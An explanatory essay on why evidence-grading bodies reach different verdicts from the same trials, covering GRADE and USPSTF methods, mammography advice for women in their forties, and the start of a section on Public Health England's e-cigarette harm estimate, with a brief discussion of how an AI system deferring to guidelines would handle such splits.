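# When authoritative bodies grade the same evidence and disagree, and what an AI system should report

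## How a body gets from studies to a verdict

In 2024, expert panels in the United States and Canada weighed much the same trials of breast cancer screening. The American statement, USPSTF's *Breast Cancer* (2024), recommended a mammogram every two years for a woman of 43. The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care's *Draft recommendations* of that spring suggested not screening women of her age systematically, though any who still wanted a mammogram after hearing the benefits and harms could have one.

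The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) advises on preventive care for people without symptoms. It and its Canadian counterpart are grading bodies, organisations that review evidence and publish a conclusion meant to guide others. Some medical societies and government agencies are also grading bodies. A body's overall conclusion is its verdict, and a split occurs when two or more bodies reach different verdicts from overlapping evidence. A split can occur even when nobody has misread a study, because a panel makes a series of choices to get from the trials to its advice. Many of these choices are matters of judgement, and two careful panels can differ on any of them.

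Many bodies make these choices using one scheme, GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). An informal collaboration began work on it in 2000, and according to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*, more than 120 organisations in over 20 countries now endorse or use it. The Canadian task force uses GRADE, while the American one has its own scheme, which resembles GRADE but differs in important ways.

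### From a question to a pooled number

A panel starts by fixing its question. Guyatt (2025), in *Core GRADE 1*, breaks a question into population, intervention, comparison and outcome. The comparison is easy to overlook, but a drug can look good beside no treatment and poor beside the best existing drug, and both results can be correct. For its 2024 statement, the USPSTF commissioned a review that compared ways of screening, such as different starting ages and intervals, and relied on its older reviews for the comparison with no screening. The Canadian panel commissioned an updated review comparing screening with no screening. Panels also have to choose outcomes, and a body that lists only deaths will draw up a different table from the same trials than one that also lists unnecessary surgery.

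The next step is the search. A systematic review looks for all the studies on a question by a stated method, assesses their quality and combines their results where possible. Reviewers must first decide which kinds of study to admit. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, so the groups should otherwise be alike. An observational study follows people whose treatment was not left to chance, and other differences between them may explain the result. But a review that admits only trials can miss rare harms. *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) notes that trials may not report harms such as suicide attempts, and encourages reviewers to look for them in non-randomised studies. The evidence on benefit and the evidence on harm may then come from rather different people.

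Reviewers also check each study for faults that could bias its result. They ask whether the staff who enrolled patients knew which group the next one would join, whether the people recording outcomes knew who had received the treatment, and how many patients dropped out. The same fault can matter more for one outcome than for another within a trial. The *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of an unblinded trial that records both strokes and deaths, where knowing who got the drug can bias a diagnosis of stroke much more easily than a count of deaths.

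Where the studies are similar enough, reviewers pool them in a meta-analysis, which yields one estimate and a range of plausible values around it. For outcomes that either happen or do not, they usually pool a relative measure such as the relative risk: the risk with the treatment divided by the risk without it. Relative risks tend to hold steady from one population to another, which makes them good for averaging. What a patient gains, however, is the absolute effect, the number of people per 1,000 whose outcome changes, and this depends on the baseline risk, meaning the risk without treatment. The formula is short:

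deaths prevented = baseline risk × (1 − relative risk)

Take an invented pill that lowers the risk of dying from some disease over ten years, with a relative risk of 0.85.

| Deaths per 1,000 without the pill | Deaths per 1,000 with it | Deaths prevented per 1,000 | People taking it per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 0.3 | about 3,300 |
| 20 | 17 | 3 | about 330 |
| 200 | 170 | 30 | about 33 |

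A newspaper could truthfully report a 15% cut in deaths for every row. Two bodies that agree on the 0.85 may still base their verdicts on different rows, because they advise different populations or take their baseline risk from different sources.

### How sure, and how much is enough

Certainty of evidence is how confident reviewers are that an estimated effect is close to the true one. In GRADE, reviewers assign each outcome one of four levels of certainty. High certainty means they are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate. Moderate certainty means the true effect is probably close to the estimate but could be substantially different. Low certainty means it may well be substantially different, and very low certainty means it probably is.

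Randomised trials start with a high rating and observational studies with a low one. Reviewers then lower the rating by one or two levels for any of five problems: faults in the studies, unexplained disagreement between their results, evidence that addresses the question only indirectly, imprecise estimates, and signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished. They can raise the rating for a very large effect, an effect that grows with the dose, or remaining biases that would have hidden the effect rather than created it.

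Grading requires judgement at each step. Suppose a set of trials raises slight concerns on three counts. One reviewer doesn't lower the rating for any of them and rates the evidence high, another takes off one level and rates it moderate, and Schünemann and colleagues treat both as defensible. They expect "legitimate disagreement" and claim only that GRADE makes reviewers show their judgements, not that it makes them agree. The choice of outcomes also affects the overall rating, which is usually the lowest among the outcomes critical to the decision, as BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* explains. A panel that adds one poorly studied outcome to its critical list can therefore lower the overall rating.

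A panel must also decide how large an effect has to be before it counts as important. GRADE users often call this decision threshold the minimally important difference. A panel using GRADE needs the threshold before it can finish rating the evidence, because the GRADE Working Group now defines certainty as certainty that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a range.

Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 2*, use trials of corticosteroids for pneumonia to show how the choice of threshold affects a certainty rating. The pooled estimate was 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range of 6 to 52 fewer. If a panel regards 5 deaths per 1,000 as the smallest important difference, the whole range exceeds its threshold and it does not rate the evidence down for imprecision. A panel that sets the threshold at 10 does rate it down, because part of the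 range falls short. With no other concerns, the first panel would write that the treatment has an important benefit, and the second that it "likely" has one. The panels disagree about how large a benefit matters to patients, but because this shows up in their certainty ratings, most readers would think they disagree about the quality of the trials.

Reviewers who want to minimize such value judgements can set the threshold at zero and ask only whether there is any effect. This usually works, but Guyatt and colleagues concede that it fails when the estimate is very close to zero, because a finding of "little or no effect" still requires a definition of "little". They want the threshold to reflect patients' values, but admit that evidence about those values is usually limited.

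### From evidence to advice

To decide what to recommend, a panel weighs benefits against harms and burdens, and considers how certain it is of them and what patients value. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025) adds cost, feasibility, acceptability and equity as secondary considerations, which matter most when the decision concerns a whole population. The USPSTF leaves financial cost out of its assessment of benefits and harms. It also accepts weaker evidence for harms than for benefits, reasoning that doctors have a special duty not to injure people who came to them healthy.

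In the middle row of the table, two bodies accept that the invented pill prevents 3 deaths and causes 12 serious bleeds per 1,000 people. Body A considers preventing one death worth up to ten bleeds, so it would accept up to 30 bleeds to prevent 3 deaths, and it recommends the pill. Body B would accept only three bleeds per death prevented, or 9 in total, so it recommends against the pill. Because they already agree about what the pill does, a large new trial that confirmed every number would not change either recommendation.

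Under GRADE, a recommendation is for or against a course of action and is either strong or conditional (older documents write "weak"). A strong recommendation means that most people in the situation would want the recommended course, and doctors can offer it routinely. A conditional one means that a majority would want it but many would not, so the doctor should help each patient decide. The strength of a recommendation is separate from the certainty of the evidence. Schünemann and colleagues describe high-certainty evidence that adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy extends life by a few months in one form of advanced lung cancer. Because the added treatment is also harsh, a panel may recommend it only conditionally. Conversely, a panel may strongly recommend vitamin K for a patient on the blood thinner warfarin who is bleeding inside the skull, despite low-certainty evidence, because the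 danger is so great. Low-certainty evidence normally leads to a conditional recommendation, and such exceptions are few.

The American task force folds certainty and the size of the net benefit (benefit minus harm) into a single letter. The USPSTF procedure manual sets out the grid:

| Certainty | Substantial net benefit | Moderate | Small | Zero or negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | A | B | C | D |
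| Moderate | B | B | C | D |
| Low | I | I | I | I |

Grades A and B mean that doctors should offer the service, C means that they should offer it selectively according to the patient's circumstances and preferences, and D means that they should discourage it. An I statement means that the evidence is insufficient to judge the balance of benefits and harms, and the task force does not count it as a recommendation. The Association of Health Care Journalists notes that the Affordable Care Act of 2010 required private insurers to cover services graded A or B without a copay, so the choice between B and C can affect what patients pay.

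Certainty has a different meaning in this grid than in GRADE. The USPSTF's *Grade Definitions* defines it as the likelihood that the task force has judged the net benefit correctly, whereas a GRADE rating begins with the effect on one outcome at a time. "Moderate" from one body therefore does not translate directly into "moderate" from another. The two schemes also differ on weak evidence. At low certainty the American grid allows only an I (insufficient evidence), while Schünemann and colleagues urge GRADE panels to make a conditional recommendation even then, because doctors and patients still have to decide. One body may thus report insufficient evidence where another, equally unsure, suggests a course of action. The Canadian advice on mammograms for women in their forties, for example, is a conditional recommendation based on evidence that the panel rated very low.

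A body can change the recommendation attached to a grade without changing the assessment the grade stands for. Since 1998, a C grade from the USPSTF has meant a close balance with a small net benefit. The task force at first made no recommendation either way for services graded C, then in 2007 recommended against routine use, and since 2012 has recommended selective use. A grade needs the votes of two-thirds of the USPSTF membership, but readers can't tell from it how united the panel was, because the task force publishes no minority reports and keeps no record of the vote count.

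### Three layers, and an AI system that defers

A verdict can have three layers. The finding is an estimate of what happens, such as 3 fewer deaths per 1,000. The certainty rating is how much to trust that estimate, and the recommendation is what to do about it. Many documents stop before the recommendation. Systematic reviews are supposed to end with the certainty rating and leave recommendations to others, and some agencies that assess chemicals publish only a finding about hazard (whether a substance can cause harm at all), without estimating risk (how likely harm is at real exposures). Comparing one body's finding with another's recommendation can make the two seem to disagree when they don't. When they do disagree, better studies may settle a dispute over a finding, but cannot by themselves settle a dispute over a recommendation that depends on how many bleeds are acceptable to prevent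 one death.

People increasingly put such questions to AI systems, and developers have to decide how the systems should answer. One option is a deferring AI system, which reports the conclusions of grading bodies instead of its own reading of the studies. The case for it resembles the case for guidelines. Schünemann and colleagues observe that doctors rarely explore the evidence as thoroughly as a panel does or think as much about the trade-offs. A panel also publishes its method and names the people who answer for its verdict, and anyone can check the system's answer against a public document. These advantages remain even if the system reads studies very well. It would still sometimes be wrong, and if it were widely used, it would pass the same error to a great many people.

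The rule works when the bodies agree. If the woman of 43 asks such a system whether to have a mammogram, it has two conclusions to defer to, and the rule does not specify which one to report. The system could choose by her country, the date of each document or the rigour of each method, but these criteria may favour different bodies. It could instead tell her that the authorities disagree. That would be accurate, but it might create a false balance, the impression that both sides have equal support when the evidence favours one. It also would not tell her whether the panels disagree about what mammograms do or about how much benefit is enough. A developer who wants a deferring system therefore has to decide which verdict it should report, and whether reporting the disagreement is enough.

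## Mammograms for women in their forties

A woman in her forties can find at least four different recommendations on mammograms. In 2024, the USPSTF gave screening a B grade for women from 40 to 74, based on moderate certainty of a moderate net benefit. The same year, the Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care, which has since closed, suggested against systematic screening in a draft. In *Screening for Breast Cancer in Asymptomatic, Average-Risk Adult Females* (2026), the American College of Physicians, a large society of internal medicine specialists, advises doctors to discuss risk, preferences and uncertainty with each woman in her forties, and to start mammograms every two years if she then wants them. The American College of Radiology, whose members read the images, urges women to have a mammogram every year starting at 40.

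In practice, the four recommendations differ less than their wording suggests. A woman of 43 who knows the harms and asks for a mammogram should get one under any of them. If she has no firm view, her doctor offers her one under the American advice, while a Canadian programme that followed the draft would not invite her.

The American position has also moved back and forth. In 1989 the USPSTF advised mammograms only from age 50. It called the evidence for women in their forties insufficient in 1996, gave screening from 40 a B in 2002, lowered that to a C in 2009, kept the C in 2016, and returned to a B in 2024. No new trial with an unscreened group appeared between 2016 and 2024, so the same trials have supported both grades.

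The Canadian body's *Breast Cancer Update (2023)* attributed the difference between the two countries' advice to different populations, different health systems and a different emphasis on shared decisions. At the time, the Canadian advice excluded women with a family history of breast cancer, whom the American advice covered. The 2024 Canadian draft includes women with a moderate family history or dense breasts, so the two populations are now mostly the same, but the countries still disagree.

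### What the trials found

Researchers began most of the screening trials more than 30 years ago. They invited one group of women for mammograms, left the other to usual care, and counted deaths from breast cancer in both. The Canadian task force pooled eight trials and got a relative risk of 0.85, with a plausible range of 0.78 to 0.93. For women in their forties it turned this into 0.27 fewer breast cancer deaths per 1,000 over ten years (0.13 to 0.40 fewer). Those figures imply a baseline of about 1.8 deaths per 1,000 without screening:

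1.8 × (1 − 0.85) = 0.27

That is one death prevented for every 3,700 women or so. The panel rated the certainty of this estimate as low.

The USPSTF recommends screening, but it cites the less favourable trial result. Its pooled estimate for women aged 39 to 49, from nine trials, is 0.92, with a range of 0.75 to 1.02. Because the range includes 1, these trials alone are compatible with no benefit. Applied to the Canadian baseline, 0.92 would mean 0.14 deaths prevented per 1,000, about half the Canadian figure.

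Much of the gap between 0.85 and 0.92 comes from how each body handled age. The Canadian panel applied one relative risk to every age group, so in its tables the benefit grows with age only because breast cancer deaths become more common. The American reviewers estimated each decade separately and got 0.92 for the forties, 0.86 for the fifties and 0.67 for the sixties. Both methods are defensible, but each has a drawback. Splitting the trial data by age leaves few deaths in each group, which makes each estimate imprecise. Pooling the data assumes that mammograms work as well at 43 as at 63, which is doubtful because younger women tend to have denser breasts and dense tissue hides tumours.

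Critics have long disputed how staff allocated women to groups in the Canadian National Breast Screening Study, one of the largest trials and one of the least favourable to mammograms. This well-known dispute makes little difference to the estimate for women in their forties. When the Canadian panel removed the study, along with other trials at high risk of bias, the relative risk went from 0.85 to 0.87 and the range widened to 0.74 to 1.01.

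The age of the evidence is a more serious worry. In the UK Age trial, according to a BMJ news report, researchers recruited 160,921 women aged 39 to 41 between 1990 and 1997 and assigned them either to yearly mammograms until 48 or to no screening until the national programme invited them at 50. Some experts disputed the claim that the trial showed screening saved lives, and argued that treatment had improved greatly since it began. If doctors can now cure many cancers found late, finding them early helps less. Newer machines may increase the benefit of screening by finding more of the dangerous tumours. Nobody has run a modern trial of screening against no screening to show which effect is larger.

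No trial has shown that screening lowers deaths from all causes. The Canadian estimate for women in their forties is 0.13 fewer deaths per 1,000, with a range that starts at zero. This is weak evidence against screening, because breast cancer causes a small share of deaths at any age, so a trial would have to be enormous to detect such a small change in the total.

### False alarms and overdiagnosis

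The Canadian task force used screening programme records to estimate the harms. If 1,000 women have mammograms every two years through their forties, it estimated that about 368 will be called back for more images and turn out not to have cancer, and about 55 will have a biopsy that finds no cancer. It rated this evidence as moderate, higher than any of its evidence on benefit. The records date from 2011 and 2012, and recall rates have risen since, so the true number of false alarms may be somewhat higher.

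Opinions differ on how much a recall matters. The American College of Radiology points out that most recalls end after a few extra images, and cites research finding that the anxiety is brief and has no lasting effect on health. The Canadian review of patients' values found that women considered additional testing an important loss of quality of life, though much smaller than the loss from having cancer.

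Overdiagnosis, a different kind of harm, means finding a real cancer that would never have caused symptoms in the woman's lifetime, because it grows too slowly or because something else would have killed her first. A pathologist examining the tissue can't tell such a cancer from a dangerous one, so doctors treat it, often with surgery, radiation or hormone drugs. No woman can learn that she was overdiagnosed. Many women who believe that screening saved their lives are right, but others had a cancer that would never have harmed them.

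Researchers can estimate overdiagnosis only by comparing groups. Screening brings some diagnoses forward, so a screened group has more cancers at first. If all of those cancers would eventually have been found without screening, the unscreened group should catch up after screening ends. Any excess that persists is overdiagnosis. The USPSTF puts it at 11% to 19% of the cancers diagnosed in suitable trials, while the radiologists say well-designed studies give 10% or less. For women in their forties, the Canadian panel estimated about 2 cases per 1,000 over ten years from trials, though one observational study suggested several times as many. The panel considered both estimates very uncertain.

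Follow-up of the UK Age trial suggests that screening in a woman's fifties would have found the cancers overdiagnosed in her forties anyway. For a woman who plans to start screening at 50, starting at 40 may therefore make overdiagnosis earlier but not much more likely. If she is overdiagnosed, she would still live as a cancer patient for up to ten more years.

### The Canadian threshold

The Canadian task force agreed on its decision thresholds with patients and clinical experts. For breast cancer deaths, it used a threshold of 1 fewer death per 1,000 women over ten years, and also tried 0.5. The trial estimate was 0.27, below both thresholds, so the panel wrote that screening "may make little to no difference" to breast cancer deaths among women in their forties.

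A threshold of 1 death prevented per 1,000 women is very demanding at this age. If only 1.8 women in 1,000 would die of breast cancer over the decade, mammograms would have to prevent more than half of those deaths to reach it. The most favourable evidence the panel had came from cohort studies comparing women who went for screening with women who did not. These showed a reduction of 52%, or 0.94 deaths per 1,000, which is still below the threshold.

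The panel's figures for older women show another difficulty. They are all per 1,000 women over ten years, and for women in their fifties the panel assumes that screening starts at 50.

| Age | Deaths prevented, from trials | Deaths prevented, from cohort studies | Recalls without cancer | Biopsies without cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–49 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 368 | 55 |
| 50–59 | 0.50 | 1.72 | 366 | 46 |
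| 60–69 | 0.65 | 2.24 | 257 | 33 |
| 70–74 | 0.92 | 3.17 | 220 | 30 |

Screening prevented fewer than 1 death per 1,000 women in every age group in the trials. A panel that applied the threshold to trials alone would have had to advise against mammograms at every age, but this panel suggests screening from 50 to 74. For women aged 50 to 59, the trial benefit equals the lower threshold of 0.5, and the evidence is, if anything, more fragile than for women in their forties. When the panel excluded trials at high risk of bias, only one trial remained for women in their fifties, and it showed no effect.

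The panel gave three reasons for treating the two decades differently: observational studies put the benefit above 1 per 1,000 from age 50, the harms shrink with age, and women over 50 value the trade-off differently. The first reason has some merit, but the panel rated those studies as very low certainty and said they probably overstate the benefit, because women who attend screening differ from those who don't. The harms shrink mainly after 60, and a woman who starts at 50 faces almost as many recalls as one who starts at 40.

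The remaining factor is patients' preferences, on which the panel had a review of 82 studies. In some of them, researchers described a screening programme that prevents 0.5 deaths per 1,000 women over ten years but leads to 239 to 330 additional tests and 2 to 10 overdiagnoses. The panel concluded that a majority of women in their forties may not see the benefits as greater than the harms, whereas a large majority of women in their fifties may. Women on either side of 50 judged the same numbers differently, which is a fair reason to advise them differently.

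It depends on those being the right numbers, however. When researchers described a larger benefit, a majority of women in their forties came out in favour too. Other studies asked how much harm women of 40 and over would accept to prevent one death from breast cancer. Dividing the Canadian harms by the deaths prevented gives figures to set beside their answers:

| Per breast cancer death prevented | Recalls | Biopsies | Overdiagnoses |
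|---|---|---|---|
| Forties, trial estimate | 1,360 | 203 | 7 |
| Forties, cohort estimate | 390 | 58 | 2 |
| Fifties, trial estimate | 730 | 92 | 4 |
| What a majority of women may accept | a few hundred | 10–15 | up to 6 |

If the trials are right, screening in the forties leads to more recalls, biopsies and overdiagnoses than most women say they would accept. If the cohort studies are right, only the biopsies exceed that limit. The truth probably lies between the two. Trials count every woman invited, including those who never went, so they understate the benefit for a woman who has a mammogram. If two-thirds of the invited women had attended, for example, the trials' 0.27 would become about 0.4, still less than half the cohort figure.

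The Canadian panel acknowledged most of this. It called both the benefits and the harms small, noted that some women care little about false alarms as long as screening saves lives, and made its recommendation conditional for that reason. The recommendation is reasonable, but the panel did not reach it by applying the threshold of 1 per 1,000. Its trial estimate for women in their fifties also fell below that threshold, which a reader who saw only "little to no difference" would not guess.

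### The American models

The USPSTF based its estimate of the size of the benefit on simulations by six teams. In this kind of simulation, researchers create a large imaginary population of women and assign each one a chance of developing a tumour, a tumour growth rate, a chance that a mammogram finds the tumour and a chance that treatment works. They then run the same population through different screening schedules and compare the number of deaths. In the median model, starting at 40 instead of 50 prevented 1.3 more deaths per 1,000 women over a lifetime of screening. Four teams with models specific to Black women estimated 1.8.

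In the models, starting screening at 40 instead of 50 led to about 60% more false positives, with roughly 500 more false positives and 2 more overdiagnosed cancers per 1,000 women. That is about 400 false positives and one or two overdiagnoses for each additional death prevented, close to the Canadian ratios based on cohort studies.

The American figure of 1.3 is better compared with the Canadian task force's own model than with the Canadian trial figure of 0.27. The trial figure covers ten years and counts women who skipped their appointments, while a lifetime model also counts deaths that screening at 48 prevents at 60. The Canadian model also covered a lifetime and assumed that every woman attended. In it, 28 women in 1,000 would die of breast cancer without screening, about 21.5 with screening from 50, and about 21 with screening from 40. The exact difference between starting at 50 and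 starting at 40 was 0.52 deaths per 1,000, well under half the American figure.

Part of the gap reflects real differences between the countries. In 2019, about 172 in 100,000 American women in their forties were diagnosed with breast cancer, compared with 141 in Canada. But that 22% difference is too small to explain the whole gap between 0.52 and 1.3. The rest presumably comes from assumptions about how tumours grow and how much early treatment helps, which trials of women in their forties have not settled. The Canadian panel rated its modelled figure as very low certainty. The American statement does not rate the models separately, but includes them in an overall judgement of moderate certainty.

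Some people who commented on the American draft questioned whether the evidence supported a B grade, and others thought the task force had played down the harms. The USPSTF answered that it uses models only where trials have already shown that a service works, and then only to estimate its benefit under different schedules. This rule is sensible, since trials alone could never compare dozens of schedules over a lifetime, but it is weaker for women in their forties. Although the trials clearly show a benefit across all ages together, the task force's own estimate for this decade has a range that includes no effect. The argument for screening therefore relies more on models for these women than it would for women of 60.

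The modelling also supports the best argument for starting early, which is that a woman saved in her forties has much more life ahead of her. The Canadian results show this more plainly than the American statement does. Screening from 50 to 74 gained 90 years of life and prevented 6.45 deaths per 1,000 women, or about 14 years for each death prevented. Starting at 40 gained another 16 years and prevented another 0.52 deaths, or about 31 years for each. A threshold based only on deaths gives no weight to those extra years, and a panel that counted years might have come closer to the American verdict. In the same model, about 2 fewer women per 1,000 needed chemotherapy.

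### Rising incidence and racial disparity

The USPSTF gave two further reasons for changing its 2016 recommendation. Among women in their forties, new diagnoses of invasive breast cancer rose by an average of 2% a year from 2015 to 2019. Black women are about 40% more likely than White women to die of the disease.

The rise in incidence adds little to the case for screening, because the benefit depends on the baseline risk of dying, which has been falling. The Canadian task force cites American data in which breast cancer deaths among women under 50 fell by about 1.4% a year from 2007 to 2022. It also warns that some of the extra diagnoses could be overdiagnoses. Even if deaths had risen in proportion to diagnoses, an increase from 162 to 172 diagnoses per 100,000 would raise a benefit of 0.27 per 1,000 to only about 0.29. Diagnoses rose more slowly in Canada, by 0.77% a year.

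Racial disparity is a stronger reason, though it supports a different policy at least as well. Breast cancers that lack all three of the usual treatment targets tend to be aggressive, and they are twice as common among Black women as among White women. The Canadian draft reports 21.4 deaths per 100,000 a year among Black women in their forties and 15.3 among White women. At those rates, screening with a relative risk of 0.85 would prevent about 0.32 deaths per 1,000 Black women over ten years and 0.23 per 1,000 White women.

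But starting everyone at 40 also benefits White women, so it narrows the gap only slightly. The Canadian panel describes a 2021 American modelling study in which Black women started screening at 40 and White women at 50, and the difference in death rates fell from 3 per 1,000 to 1. The panel declined to apply that result to Canada, where populations and health care differ and it lacked the data to model each group.

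Black women in the United States report having mammograms at least as often as other women. Several people told the USPSTF that the deaths come mainly from slower follow-up and worse treatment after the mammogram, which starting earlier would not fix. The task force agreed that these problems need attention but maintained that starting at 40 would significantly benefit Black women. These points can both be true, but only one of the trials enrolled many Black women, so estimates of the benefit to this group, which has the most at stake, rest largely on models.

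### The two American colleges

The American College of Physicians (ACP) collects guidelines from national bodies around the world, keeps those of high quality and writes its own guidance from them, rather than starting from the trials. AuntMinnie's *New ACP breast screening guidelines address supplemental imaging* lists the sources for 2026, which included the American task force, the Canadian draft, a European Commission initiative, the American obstetricians' college and a group of Brazilian societies. The ACP left out the American College of Radiology's evidence review because it "did not meet criteria of a systematic review".

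Drawing on reviews that others have already checked saves years of work, but it also means that the College's verdict doesn't independently confirm anyone else's. Its sources rest on much the same trials, and the Canadian panel used an American review for part of its own work. Anyone who counted verdicts to see which side has more support would count the same studies several times.

The American College of Physicians also had to make a choice, even though it relied on existing guidelines, because its sources disagreed about women in their forties. An AI system that defers to guidelines would face the same choice. The College's press release said that the harms of screening "may outweigh the uncertain benefits" at this age, which is nearly the Canadian wording. Its lead author, Amir Qaseem, told Swift, in *ACP Updates Guidance on Breast Cancer Screening for Asymptomatic, Average-Risk Women*,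 that doctors should mention a small reduction in deaths and no difference in advanced cancers. The claim about advanced cancers is less certain than it sounds, because the Canadian panel found only one trial that reported the stage of cancers at diagnosis for women in their forties, and rated its result as very uncertain.

News reports then simplified the College's advice. NEJM Clinician's *New ACP breast cancer screening recommendations* describes the statement as reaffirming a start at 50, and Neergaard (2026), in *When should you get a mammogram?*, writes that one group recently "opted for age 50". These summaries omit the advice to discuss screening with women in their forties and to screen those who want it.

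Within the month, the American College of Radiology and the Society of Breast Imaging called the new guidance "outdated and hyperbolic" and asked the physicians to defer to breast cancer specialists. Their best evidence is that women who attend screening regularly are about half as likely to die of breast cancer. The Canadian panel found nearly the same figure when it pooled observational studies, and both bodies cite the same large Canadian cohort study. But the radiologists attribute this reduction to mammograms, while the Canadian panel thinks that part of it reflects the kind of women who attend.

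Other parts of the objection are weaker. The radiologists warn of up to 10,000 additional deaths a year if American women had mammograms only every other year from 50 to 74. This figure, from a 2011 article, would be nearly a quarter of the 43,170 American women who died of breast cancer in 2023. The physicians also do not propose withholding mammograms from women in their forties who want them. The radiologists say the guidance conflicts with that of nearly every other national society, but the USPSTF's survey of those societies shows a more mixed picture. The American Cancer Society recommends starting at 45, with the option of starting at 40. The obstetricians' college wants doctors to offer mammograms from 40 and decide together with the patient, and the family physicians' academy still supported the 2016 recommendation of individual choice.

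The radiologists are right that models show yearly screening saves the most lives. In the Canadian model, screening women in their forties every year instead of every two years prevented a further 0.3 deaths per 1,000 over a lifetime and caused about 168 more recalls. The USPSTF found that yearly screening from 40 to 74 led to about 50% more false positives and overdiagnoses than screening every two years, and judged the two-year schedule the better balance. The radiologists regard these harms as minor and non-fatal, so they see little reason not to choose the schedule that prevents the most deaths. They know more about mammograms than any other group here, but they also have a financial interest in them.

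### The WISDOM trial and what comes next

All four verdicts sort women mainly by age. The largest new study since 2024, the WISDOM trial, tested sorting them by risk instead. Esserman, Fiscalini and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Risk-Based vs Annual Breast Cancer Screening*. They randomly assigned 28,372 American women aged 40 to 74 to either yearly mammograms or a schedule based on each woman's risk, which they estimated from nine genes, a score built from many small genetic variants, breast density, family history and other factors. Women at the highest risk were to have a scan every six months, alternating mammograms with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). Those at average risk were to be screened every two years. Women under 50 with less than a 1.3% chance of breast cancer in the next five years were to wait, and this group included 71% of the women in their forties on the risk-based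 schedule.

After a median of five years, the risk-based group had 21 cancers of stage IIB or worse, meaning large tumours or ones that had begun to spread, and the yearly group had 31. The rates were 30 and 48 per 100,000 women a year. The difference could be due to chance, but its confidence interval all but rules out a meaningful increase. For the trial's formal test, the investigators had decided in advance to accept up to 50 extra advanced cancers per 100,000 women a year. That limit was lenient, since it was enough to double the yearly group's rate, but the result was well within it. The investigators had also hoped to reduce biopsies, but these did not fall.

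For women in their forties, the trial's findings support less than Laura Esserman claimed when she told Fernandez (2025), in *UCSF Study Finds a Better Way to Screen for Breast Cancer*, that they "should transform clinical guidelines". Many participants ignored their schedule, and women advised to wait often had mammograms anyway. The risk-based group had only 8% fewer mammograms than the yearly group, so the two received rather similar care, which tends to produce similar results. The trial had no unscreened group, and five years is too short to say much about deaths.

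The trial strengthens the case for individual decisions in another way. Invasive cancer was more than seven times as common in the highest risk group as in the lowest, so doctors can now give a woman of 43 a more useful estimate of her risk than the average for her age. In 2024 the USPSTF found no evidence on the benefits or harms of tailoring screening to risk, and named WISDOM as a study that might provide it. A woman at low risk now has better grounds to wait, but the American recommendation is the same for her as for a woman whose risk is twice as high.

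MyPeBS, a European trial of risk-based screening, should report in 2027. In England, the AgeX trial is testing an extra mammogram for women aged 47 to 49. The University of Oxford expects to publish AgeX's first results on deaths in 2027 or 2028 and the final ones in 2032 or 2033.

Some governments are already lowering the starting age for screening. German health insurers are to cover it from 45, according to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Mammografie-Screening künftig ab 45 Jahren Kassenleistung* (2026). Manitoba will lower its starting age to 40 on 31 December 2026, despite the Canadian draft. Elizabeth Glaseman, who learned at 37 that she had breast cancer, welcomed Manitoba's change but doubted that the province had the machines, staff or space to carry it out (Gerrard, *Breast cancer screening age drops to 40*, 2026).

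## E-cigarettes: Public Health England and the World Health Organization

The mammography panels wrote the same kind of document about the same trials, but the best-known split over e-cigarettes is between an estimate by invited experts and a series of policy statements. On 19 August 2015, Public Health England (PHE), then the government's public health agency in England, issued a press release headed *E-cigarettes around 95% less harmful than tobacco estimates landmark review*, which also said that vaping could help smokers quit. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, warns that e-cigarettes are harmful and endanger the young, and says nobody has proved that they help whole populations quit.

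An e-cigarette heats a liquid, usually containing nicotine and flavourings, into a vapour that the user inhales. It burns no tobacco, and tobacco smoke causes most of the harm from ordinary cigarettes. But companies began selling e-cigarettes only in about 2006, and the cancers that smoking causes take decades to appear. Nobody can yet count the deaths from a lifetime of vaping, so any figure for the long-term harm is an indirect estimate.

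### How a panel arrived at 95%

PHE had commissioned its review from a team led by Ann McNeill of King's College London and Peter Hajek of Queen Mary University of London. The team took the 95% figure from earlier work, chiefly a paper by Nutt, Phillips and colleagues (2014), *Estimating the Harms of Nicotine-Containing Products Using the MCDA Approach*. David Nutt, a psychopharmacologist, had founded the Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs, which brought a panel of experts to London for two days in July 2013. The panel used multi-criteria decision analysis, a method for comparing things that differ in many ways and have no common measure.

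The panel chose 12 nicotine products, from cigarettes to patches, and 14 kinds of harm. Seven of the harms, including fatal disease, chronic illness and dependence, affect the user. The rest, including injury from second-hand smoke, crime and economic cost, affect other people.

Members then scored every product on every harm. The worst product for a given harm got 100, a harmless one got 0, and one half as harmful as the worst had to get 50. Cigarettes scored 100 on 12 of the 14 harms. They scored lower than e-cigarettes on deaths from overdose, because someone could directly access the nicotine liquid in a vape.

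These scores can't simply be added up, since 100 for crime may matter much less than 100 for fatal disease. The panel therefore gave each harm a weight. Members asked how large the gap was between the most and least harmful products, and how much they cared about that gap. Among harms to users, they cared most about illness and gave it a weight of 100. Among harms to others, they gave 100 to economic cost. They then compared these two gaps directly, judged the economic one 70% as important, and multiplied the weights for harms to others by 0.7. A computer program scaled all the weights to add up to 100, which left 67 for harms to users and 33 for harms to others. A product's total is its weighted average:

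total harm = sum of (weight × score) ÷ 100

Here is a smaller version with three harms and invented numbers.

| Harm | Raw weight | Scaled weight | Cigarettes' score | Vapes' score | Vapes' points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease in the user | 100 | 50 | 100 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Dependence | 30 | 15 | 100 | 10 | 1.5 |
| Cost to the country | 100 × 0.7 = 70 | 35 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 100 | | | 4.0 |

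In the real exercise, cigarettes totalled 99.6, small cigars 67, pipes 22 and water pipes 14. Snus, a Swedish oral tobacco, scored 5, e-cigarettes 4, and nicotine patches and similar medicines about 2.

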